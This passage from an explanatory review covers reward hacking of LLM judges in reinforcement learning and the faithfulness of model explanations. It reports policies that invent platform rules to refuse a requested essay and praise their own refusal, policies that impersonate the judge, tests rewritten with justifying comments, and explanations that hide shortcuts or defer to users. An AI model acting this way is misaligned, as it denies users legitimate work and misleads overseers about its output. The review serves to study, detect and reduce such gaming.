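| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The three biases that led to gaming on health questions followed the same order. When a feature often appears in good responses, training that rewards quality makes the feature more common. The policy then receives the judge's bonus more often, and training begins to reinforce the feature directly. This is a plausible explanation for six results, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the odds ratio.

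The policy did not game the judge in two of the eight combinations of bias and task. In one, the judge favoured phrases of blessing in instruction following, and in the other it favoured a particular format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced either, which would fit the exposure account.

### Is it the judge's quality or its lead over the policy?

A poor judge may be easy to game because it makes many mistakes, or because the policy has become more capable than the judge. A different researcher named Wang tried to separate the two explanations with experiments on school mathematics. The judges saw a problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer, and gave a one-word verdict without any reasoning.

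With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. As a control, Wang trained the same policies with a reward for the correct final answer. The larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy in this control, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy showed no detectable gain even in the control, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed entirely to the judge. However, its accuracy stayed near 0.32 in the control, which suggests that the judge's reward caused the fall to 0.25.

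The next table shows how deeply the small policy gamed each judge. Judge quality is the chance that the judge initially scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The depth of gaming is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate as a share of the largest possible rise.

| Judge | Parameters | Judge quality | Depth of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.98 |
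| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones in the same family, but this did not always hold across families. The OLMo judge with 7 billion parameters did no better than the Qwen judge with 3 billion. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, higher quality tended to go with shallower gaming (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

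One planned comparison counts against the idea that the gap between judge and policy determines how quickly the policy learns to fool the judge. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge 6.3 times its size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge 4.9 times its size. If a wider gap protected the judge, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long to fool it. But the smaller policy reached half the maximum depth after about 26 steps, while the larger policy, which had a better judge, took about 90. However, 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the policy.

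In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The trained model was at first slightly worse than the judge at solving these problems, but it soon became better. Its rewards then kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant.

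When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, gaming came sooner. They describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. But weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap between it and the policy, so either could explain the result.

Zhou argues that a judge's independence from the answer it is shown matters more than its ability. After self-play training, a judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, even though it could solve the problems itself. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was shown, it accepted only 1.2%. Answering first works only if the judge can do the task itself, and in a programming test it slightly worsened the results with the smallest judge.

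A check of 220 wrong-looking answers that had fooled the judges in Wang's experiments found mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The plan was wrong in 127, the arithmetic was wrong in 54, and 28 were based on a misreading of the problem. One solution added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. In most of the experiments, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were also shorter on average than those that didn't. The policies didn't discover strange strings like "{". These results fit the exposure account, since nobody had planted unusual patterns and the policies already made plausible mistakes.

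### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score immediately. They trained the judges to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the standard. They then used the judges' scores as rewards to train policies to follow general user instructions, for up to 1,200 steps.

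On a fixed set of responses, the two kinds of judge had similar agreement with the standard, at 0.88 for a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters and 0.86 for a reasoning judge with 4 billion, but using them in training led to very different results.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually gamed it. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the standard judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the gaming but didn't prevent it. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by the standard judge raised its agreement to 0.90, but the policies still gamed it.

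With the reasoning judges, the standard judge's scores rose too, even though Liu and colleagues found, on reading the outputs of a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B, that it had learned to avoid the task. One user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a comment praising the refusal, and an invented set of rules that banned exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy throughout more than 100 outputs.

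The standard judge kept giving these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time when it was the judge in a public test of creative writing. Training with the reasoning judges had therefore led the policy to a strategy that worked on stronger judges too.

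The strategy appeared late. Scores from the standard judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so a shorter experiment might have missed the strategy.

How the judge learned to reason also mattered. The successful reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the standard judge's reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning. Judges trained with reinforcement learning alone led to the same kind of gaming as non-reasoning judges. The standard judge gave higher scores to policies trained with judges that reasoned for longer, about 980 tokens on average compared with 43. Since a policy can fool the standard judge, higher scores don't prove that those policies were better.

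Reasoning had mixed effects in the programming experiments by Wong and colleagues, where the judge had to detect gaming. By the end of training, Qwen3 235B was more accurate with reasoning than without it, but GLM 5.1 was less accurate. With reasoning, GLM 5.1 seemed more easily persuaded by code comments that justified replacing the tests.

### What probably applies to graded explanations

Applying these results to classifiers that write explanations is an inference, but the basic mechanism should be the same. Under GRPO, a bad explanation becomes more common only if the policy writes it and the grader scores it above the other explanations for the same item.

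In VULPO's test of judges for vulnerability detection, GPT-4.1 mini gave undeserved credit to at least 30 of 400 analyses. At that rate, a training step with 256 analyses would contain roughly 19 undeserved rewards, compared with fewer than one if GPT-OSS-120B were the judge. These numbers can't be compared directly with the lowest exposure in the mathematics experiments, because the 30 analyses may have been wrong in many different ways. A policy can most easily learn to exploit a mistake that earns credit across many inputs, such as naming the right type of flaw without explaining its cause.

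Supervised fine-tuning could plant such habits by accident. In the mathematics experiments, when 4% of the training examples contained a pattern, the policy later produced it in about 4% of its responses. Developers often use another language model to write the explanations for fine-tuning, and that model may use stock phrases far more often than that. If the grader rewards one of those phrases, the phrase's exposure will be high from the first step.

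A policy may first learn to exploit features that usually accompany good explanations. A good explanation of why a post is hateful normally names the target and cites a rule, so both features would become more common as the explanations improve. If a grader rewards them without checking whether they are correct, the policy could then learn to name a target and cite a rule for every post.

Items that are hard to explain are the most likely to encourage a classifier's gaming, and they aren't always hard to label. A policy may label a meme correctly and still be unable to explain the joke. If seven honest explanations score badly and one confident, made-up explanation scores well, the made-up one gets a large advantage. Gating doesn't prevent this if all eight labels are right.

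A model's explanations could also invent rules in moderation, by citing a platform rule that doesn't exist. A judge with the platform's actual rules could catch this, but the experiments with reference answers show that a judge can accept nonsense even when it has the right material.

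## Does a highly graded explanation show how the label was reached?

A high grade doesn't show how a classifier reached its label if the grader reads only text. The classifier described earlier, which flags any post containing the word "immigrants", can explain its label for "immigrants are parasites" in the same words as a classifier that relied on the comparison to parasites. The grader gives both the same score, so training reinforces the shortcut as strongly as the sound judgement.

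A text-only grader can even favour explanations that hide a shortcut. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to fill gaps in sentences with a male or female pronoun. Each sentence named a profession, such as toolmaker, and the instructions forbade relying on gender stereotypes. A reward model scored ten responses to each question, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest.

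An explanation counted as unfaithful if the answer matched the stereotype, the answer changed when the profession was replaced with "person", and the explanation didn't mention the profession's influence. The share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with one reward model and stayed about level, at 13.2%, with another. A second task, in which the model had to solve mathematics problems without using a solution included in the prompt, suggests why this can happen. Correct responses that acknowledged using the solution scored lower than correct responses that didn't mention it.

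Liu and colleagues at Meta report a related problem in content moderation. They say that as training with a label reward went on, their models increasingly wrote rationales to fit the correct label instead of reasoning from the post. This is an interpretation, because the paper's "faithfulness" and factuality scores only compare a reasoning trace with its instructions and with the policy. Neither score involves changing a post to see what its label depends on.

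### Earlier attempts to reward explanations

Researchers were using reinforcement learning to train explanations long before GRPO. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a model to explain why a photograph shows a particular species of bird. The model received the photograph and the species that a classifier had predicted. It learned partly by imitating human descriptions and partly from this reward:

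reward = probability of the correct species, given only the sentence

A separate network estimated the probability of the right species from the sentence alone. "This is a white bird with grey wings" fits many species and scores low, while a sentence that mentions a rare feature, such as a red eye, scores higher. The network identified the right species from 59% of the trained model's sentences, compared with 22% of sentences from a model that only described the photograph. Because the trained model had been trained to raise this score, the researchers also asked two experienced bird watchers to rank sentences from five models. The trained model had the best average rank, 2.78, compared with 3.11 for the description-only model.

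The reward doesn't depend on the photograph or on how the classifier reached its prediction. The researchers also showed that a label can strongly shape an explanation. When they labelled a photograph of a cliff swallow as a "painted bunting", a colourful species, the model mentioned colours that weren't in the picture.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, tried to make the explanation part of the decision. One network, the selector, reads a beer review and picks out some of its words. A second network, the predictor, sees only those words and estimates the reviewer's rating. Training both together lowers this cost:

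cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches

The penalty is λ₁ for each selected word plus λ₂ for each switch, a point where the selection starts or stops. Selecting the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from the middle of a review gives a penalty of 6λ₁ + 2λ₂. Six scattered words give 6λ₁ + 12λ₂, so the penalty favours short, connected phrases. The selector is trained by reinforcement learning, with a lower loss counting as a higher reward. When it explained ratings of a beer's appearance, 96.3% of the words it chose came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. A method based on attention, the weights a network gives to different words, reached 80.6%.

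The predictor can't use words it never receives, so the selection seems bound to contain the real reason. But the selector reads the whole review. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, showed that the two networks can develop a code. Here is how it could work on two invented reviews:

| Review | Selected text | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, with no head. | the comma | Negative |
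| Dark, with a huge head. | the full stop | Positive |

The selector works out the label from the full review and encodes it in the punctuation mark it selects. The predictor only has to learn which mark goes with which label. Its predictions are right and the selections are as short as possible, but the selections don't explain how the label was reached.

Yu and colleagues found signs of such a code when they trained Lei and colleagues' system with tight limits on the selection. The system tended to select colour words. In a positive review that praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it chose "dark-brown/black color". The researchers suspect that some colours had come to stand for good reviews and others for bad ones.

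The remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words left over. Training rewards the selector for making this network fail. In the invented example, the leftover words "Cloudy with no head" give the label away, so the selector would lose reward for using the punctuation code. The table shows results on reviews of appearance, where a classifier given the full text was right 87.1% of the time.

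| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the review | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Reads the review, trained with the third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Also receives a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Also receives a predicted label, trained with the third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The second column shows that the words the selector left out still contained nearly all the evidence, even though giving it a predicted label made its selections look excellent in the first column.

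### Testing what a label depends on

A language model that explains its labels is even less constrained, because it can use the whole post to choose the label, whatever its explanation cites. Researchers test what the label depends on by changing the input and running the classifier again.

One test deletes the evidence that the explanation cites. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out the usual measure, comprehensiveness. Its counterpart, sufficiency, keeps only the cited evidence:

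- comprehensiveness = score for the label on the full text − score without the cited words
- sufficiency = score for the label on the full text − score on the cited words alone

If the cited words produced the label, the first difference should be large and the second small. (Some papers reverse the scale for sufficiency, so that higher is better.) The two classifiers from the start of this section both cite the word "parasites". The invented scores below show how they might compare.

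| Input | Relies on the comparison | Relies on "immigrants" |
|---|---|---|
| immigrants are parasites | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| immigrants are | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| parasites | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency | 0.17 | 0.92 |

The test exposes the shortcut, but its results can mislead. Deleting a word can leave a fragment such as "Immigrants are", and a classifier may react to the broken sentence as well as to the missing word. If a post contains two insults, deleting one may change nothing even though the classifier used both. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that sufficiency scores reflect the effect of the surrounding text, so they give only relative information about the cited words. Deletion tests can also give conflicting results. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites a study which found that the explanations that did best on one measure,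 the number of important words that must be deleted before the label changes, could have the worst sufficiency.

A second test adds to or changes the input and, if the label changes as a result, checks whether the explanation mentions the edit. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model answers "to be helpful". When the researchers add that Jordan did so "secretly", the answer becomes "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

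Over many such pairs, they calculate the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose an insertion changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and the explanations mention it in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the others. The correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) ÷ (50 × 50) = 0.6

A model scores zero if its explanations always mention the insertion or never mention it. The test covers only what the researchers inserted, so it doesn't show why the model gave its original answer. It also counts an insertion as having no influence if the insertion made the model less certain but didn't change its answer.

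A third test asks whether an explanation helps a reader to predict the classifier's behavior on altered inputs, which researchers call simulatability. The reader can be a person or another language model. (The simulator that Shu and colleagues built predicted what people would decide. This one predicts what the classifier will do.)

benefit = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

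A reader told that a post broke the rules by comparing people to parasites will expect "immigrants are neighbours" to pass. The shortcut classifier flags it, so the explanation has misled the reader. But a reader who knows the right answer can also predict correctly without using the explanation, and an explanation can support good predictions on one set of altered posts and fail on another. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness where the predictor must be a person or an LLM judge, so the result depends on who is predicting.

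### Using the tests as rewards

Cheah and colleagues turned the insertion test into a reward for GRPO:

reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion when it changed the answer, or omits it when it didn't; otherwise 0

Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were trained on questions about social situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. The data was balanced so that half the insertions had changed the model's answer. Otherwise, a model could have earned most of the reward by always or never mentioning the insertion.

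For randomly inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For inserted opinions, such as a remark that a teacher favours answer A, the paper reports 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. It reports the same two figures for a different experiment, so they may be a mistake. The skill transferred poorly between the two kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on opinions, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

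In the other experiment, supervised fine-tuning taught the models to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at it but still rarely mentioned the influence in their explanations, so detecting an influence and reporting it seem to be separate skills.

The reward also has weaknesses. The researchers recorded which insertions mattered to the original model and didn't update the record as the policy changed, so some of the improvement may come from answers drifting towards that record. Software detects a mention by looking for the inserted word, so it would presumably also accept "the word 'secretly' did not affect my answer", the opposite of what the reward should encourage. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers found no sign that the models were copying the question to guarantee a match.

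In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used the prediction test to train a model's reasoning traces. They added a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and recorded the model's trace and answer. A second language model, the simulator, then had to predict what the first would answer without the cue. They trained the model to imitate traces that led to correct predictions and to avoid misleading ones. When a trace was misleading, the model tried up to ten times to rewrite it so that the simulator would predict correctly.

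On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator initially caught 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed GPT-OSS-120B's answer. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In another task, the user asked whether eating a husband's last donut was wrong and suggested that it wasn't. After training, the model wrote in its trace that it was wrong, gave reasons, and then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's view. The method rewards disclosure, so the model can keep deferring to users as long as it discloses this in its trace.

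The method did less well in other settings:

- **Cues against an answer.** The researchers combined detections and false alarms in one score, √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)). For Qwen3-235B-A22B on general-knowledge questions, it rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.
- **Ordinary changes to a question.** When the altered question asked about something related instead of removing a cue, training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from answers that were easier to predict even without the trace.
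- **Reinforcement learning without rewriting.** Traces grew from 137 to 187 words on average, compared with 133 when the model rewrote them. The combined score on cues that the model hadn't met in training was about 67%, compared with 81% with rewriting.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain which changes to an input would alter their behavior, then tested the explanations with five simulators of different strengths. The trained explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, which would have done better without them. The explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

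Ferreira and colleagues gave an ordinary reward model more information. They ran the policy again without the forbidden cue. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the response had used the cue, then had the reward model score the result. They added this sentence whether or not the explanation had already disclosed the cue, so leaving the cue out of the explanation no longer avoided the penalty.

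On the pronoun task, this lowered the share of unfaithful explanations from 20.8% to 10.7%. On the mathematics task, the same rule gave 28.3%, no better than the 27.2% with the ordinary reward model. A stricter rule gave 23.6%. It added the sentence only if the answer was correct with the solution in the prompt and wrong without it.

All these rewards require developers to know what to insert, remove or change. Developers of a moderation classifier could swap the group named in each post and check whether the label changes, but they would find it harder to test for a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

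### Does it help to write the reasons first?

If a model writes its label first, the explanation can't have contributed to that label. YuFeng-XGuard works this way, and its fine-tuning maximises this sum:

log P(label, given the input) + log P(explanation, given the label and the input)

The second term favours explanations that fit the label. *YuFeng-XGuard* argues that this also guides the model towards labels it can coherently justify. Even if it does, the model can easily justify a label with reasons that played no part in choosing it.

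Writing the reasons first allows them to influence the label but doesn't guarantee that they do. The model can still use the whole input when it writes the label, and it may have been likely to choose that label before it wrote any reasons. Meta's moderation models reason first, and Liu and colleagues still saw rationales fitted to the label. The models in Hase and Potts's experiments also reason first, yet before training, their traces rarely revealed the effect of a cue.

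Cheah and colleagues distinguish between causal faithfulness, where the label depends on the written reasons, and explanatory faithfulness, where the reasons reflect how the model decided. Researchers can test causal faithfulness by inserting a mistake into the trace and seeing whether the label changes. A trace can pass that test and still leave out the main influence. Suppose the word "immigrants" prompts a model to write an argument for "violation", and the argument then determines the label. Editing the argument would change the label, but reading it would not reveal what prompted it.

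Explanations written after the label can also become more informative. In Cheah and colleagues' experiment, the model was given its own answer and then explained it, and training still improved how well the explanations described what had influenced the answer. The order of label and explanation seems to matter less than whether the reward depends on a test of the model's behavior. But no experiment described here compares the two orders under the same reward.

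### An explanation as an argument to check

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't record how the model reached its label. In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe what happened inside the network, from "justification" explanations, which show how the evidence fits the label. They chose to generate justifications because these may be more useful to people who aren't experts in computer vision. A moderator can check "the post likens immigrants to parasites" against the post and the rule. If the argument holds, the post breaks the rule however the model reached its label.

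This defence depends on somebody, or something, checking the argument. Two years later, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, built a checker for bird explanations, because such systems may mention features that are typical of a species but absent from the photograph. It breaks a sentence into phrases such as "red beak", finds the part of the photograph that best matches each phrase, and scores how well the sentence fits the image. The researchers trained it on pairs of sentences, one true and one with a changed detail, such as "black head" instead of "red head":

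loss = max(0, score of the false sentence − score of the true sentence + 1)

If the true sentence scores 2.0 and the false one 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and the loss falls to zero once the true sentence leads by at least one point. The system then generates 100 candidate sentences for a photograph, discards any that aren't fluent, and keeps the highest-scoring one. VULPO's judge does a similar job for code by comparing an analysis with the record of the flaw.

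Checking arguments one at a time can still miss a pattern in the labels. The shortcut classifier would give a sound argument for flagging every dehumanising post about immigrants, and moderators would rightly approve each argument. But it would also let "refugees are parasites" through, and moderators would discover this only if they reviewed posts it hadn't flagged.

A sound argument may also do little to help someone who wants a different decision. If a lender's model generates the explanation that an applicant's debts are too high, the applicant can check the figures and may agree. But if the model based its decision on the applicant's postcode, paying off the debts won't change the outcome.

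## How can grader gaming be detected and reduced?

Developers need evidence from outside the grader to distinguish better explanations from grader gaming. Preventing gaming is harder, because correcting one weakness in a grader can lead the policy to exploit another.

### Finding the start of gaming in training logs

Researchers can test a detector only on training runs in which they know when gaming began. Wang and colleagues produced such runs with CHERRL, the environment in which they planted known biases in a judge. It uses the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, in two roles. In one role it scores each answer against the rubric. In the other it checks only whether the answer has the planted feature, such as self-praise:

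reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The policy, Qwen3-4B, learns from the sum, while the researchers record the two parts separately. At each step they calculate the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that have the feature. They define the start of gaming as the first step where both figures pass a threshold. For example, a bonus threshold of 0.10 requires one answer in five to have the feature.

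Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. In a run on health questions where the judge favoured particular words, every pair gave a step between 91 and 95. In an instruction-following run where the judge favoured a format, the steps ranged from 301 to 443 because use of the format spread slowly.

They then built an agent to find the starting point from the logs. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears and narrows down the step at which the feature took hold. The table compares the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with simpler monitors that judge three answers at each of 16 fixed steps.

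| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code, using Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code, using Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Claude Code, using Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 on the runs it caught | 3 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees the scores | 300 on the runs it caught | 3 |

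The format run accounts for 82 of the 120 steps in the specialised agent's total error. In the other five runs, its estimate was off by fewer than eight steps on average. The fixed monitors did badly because they judge each step separately. A single answer that ends with self-praise looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only when early and late answers are compared.

All six runs contained gaming, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge has several.

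An outside benchmark can also reveal gaming, unless it shares the judge's preferences. After training on instruction following, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following checkable instructions, while a policy trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, with 10.5 against 8.5.

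### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues measured gaming with a panel of three frontier models, which is too expensive for many developers. They therefore devised another measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. If a policy has learned what a rubric asks for, it should write similar answers whether or not it can see the rubric. They calculate the gap at each checkpoint as follows:

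1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers while it can see the rubric.
3. Remove the rubric and repeat the calculation for the same answers.
4. Subtract the result with the rubric from the result without it.

Suppose the average is −0.50 with the rubric and −0.60 without it, a gap of −0.10. If the averages later become −0.50 and −0.53, the gap has narrowed to −0.03, and the policy is now almost as likely to write these answers without the rubric as with it.

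In all four main runs, on medical and science questions, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. When the weaker GPT-4o mini was the training grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training, although 100 steps is a wide margin in runs of several hundred.

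The gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, but judges who didn't use the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

### What a second judge can show

When Li and colleagues had a second model grade VULPO's final answers in place of GPT-OSS-120B, VULPO's score hardly changed, from 22.60% to 22.32%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81:

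kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each judge accepted 30% of the analyses, for instance, they would agree by chance on 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²). A kappa of 0.81 would then mean they agreed on about 92%.

This makes it unlikely that VULPO's score depends on tricks that work only on GPT-OSS-120B. But both judges could be wrong about some of the analyses they agree on. They had the same instructions and the same record of each flaw, so an error in the record would mislead both. Neither was instructed to penalise false claims about unrelated flaws.

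Different language models also tend to make similar mistakes, as the two training graders did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The researchers acknowledge that even their panel of models from three companies may share weaknesses with the training graders.

A developer can look for shared errors by changing what the judges have in common. One judge could use a different rubric or none, and experts could read a sample of the trained model's explanations.

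### Giving the grader a reference

A reference helps only if the grader makes the comparison properly, which GPT-4.1 mini often failed to do in VULPO's test of judges. It also matters which model receives the reference. Two earlier methods for detecting vulnerabilities, R2Vul and ReVD, show the correct answer to a teacher model, which writes analyses for a smaller model to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their reproductions of these methods, it got 5.4% of pairs right with R2Vul and 4.6% with ReVD, down from 7.5% before training. They argue that the teacher's analyses relied on information the smaller model wouldn't have, so it learned to invent details.

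VULPO's teacher model saw only the code. A judge with access to the record then discarded the teacher's wrong analyses, and fine-tuning on the rest raised the score to 15.0%. The methods differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce ReVD exactly. Still, the result suggests that a moderation team should give an expert's notes on a post to the grader, not to the model that writes the training explanations.

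### Penalising length

Since many graders favour long answers, a developer might deduct points for length. *Learning to Learn from Context* reports a test of such a penalty, which began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and grew until the reward reached zero at 16,000. Average reasoning length fell to about 4,000 tokens, but the model's score on CL-bench also fell, from 24.6 to 20.9, which was below its score before reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged reasoning that the harder tasks required.

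A length penalty can also introduce a different bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer general requests, using this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

The experiments set the length penalty λ to 0, 4 or 8, with four runs at each setting. At λ = 8, cutting 50 tokens from an answer gains 4 points.

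| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and any change in its tendency to give in to users was not statistically significant. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

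Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models often give higher scores to confident answers. When long answers are penalized, dropping the doubt can therefore reduce the penalty and raise the reward model's score. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since both could result from shorter answers.

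A simplified model in the paper shows how this works. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's answers. Training also includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from that model. If the developer removes length from the reward, the average of each other feature changes by

change = −(correlation of the feature with length) ÷ β

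When β = 1, removing the length reward raises confidence by 0.4 if confidence has a correlation of −0.4 with length, and lowers quality by 0.3 if quality has a correlation of +0.3 with length. The correction therefore works well only if length is weakly or favourably correlated with the other features.

A benchmark of fixed answers can't detect the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can produce identical results on such a benchmark, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In the proof, the test data and the reward model stay the same and only the starting policy differs, so a developer has to examine what the policy writes after training with the corrected reward.

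A survey of 30 published correction methods found that none was published with enough evidence to rule out substitution. It recommends measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in the new outputs, and repeating the test with a second starting model.

### Removing a bias inside the reward model

Instead of adding a penalty, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, change how a reward model computes its score. Before giving a score, the model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect pairs of correct answers to the same question, one concise and one wordy. The average difference between their lists gives a direction, p, which they scale to length 1. They then remove the part of every answer's list that lies along this direction:

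corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

Suppose h and p each have only two numbers, with h = (2, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product, p · h, is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × p from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the direction of p. The reward model calculates its score from these corrected numbers. The researchers call the method mechanistic reward shaping.

In tests of the method on five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04 among answers to the same general request. When the models chose the best of 64 solutions to school math problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

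The method also reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty. Before the correction, the models were on average 22.6% less accurate at choosing the right answer when it began with an expression of doubt. A grader with this bias would discourage a moderation classifier from noting that a post is ambiguous.

The method did not fix two other biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured agreeing in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they could identify the right answer without the suggestion. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. The reward models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, and the researchers don't expect such a simple correction to remove that bias.

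They also found that earlier efforts to remove length bias had overcorrected. Some newer reward models, trained on data selected to avoid that bias, preferred concise wrong answers to wordy correct ones. Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem in a method that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction on a set of general requests. The second result is the relevant one for GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt.

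Mechanistic reward shaping needs access to a reward model's internal numbers, which developers don't have when they use a closed model as a judge. Fein and colleagues tested the method on finished answers, not during reinforcement learning, so a policy trained with it might still shift to exploiting another bias.

### Correcting several biases at once

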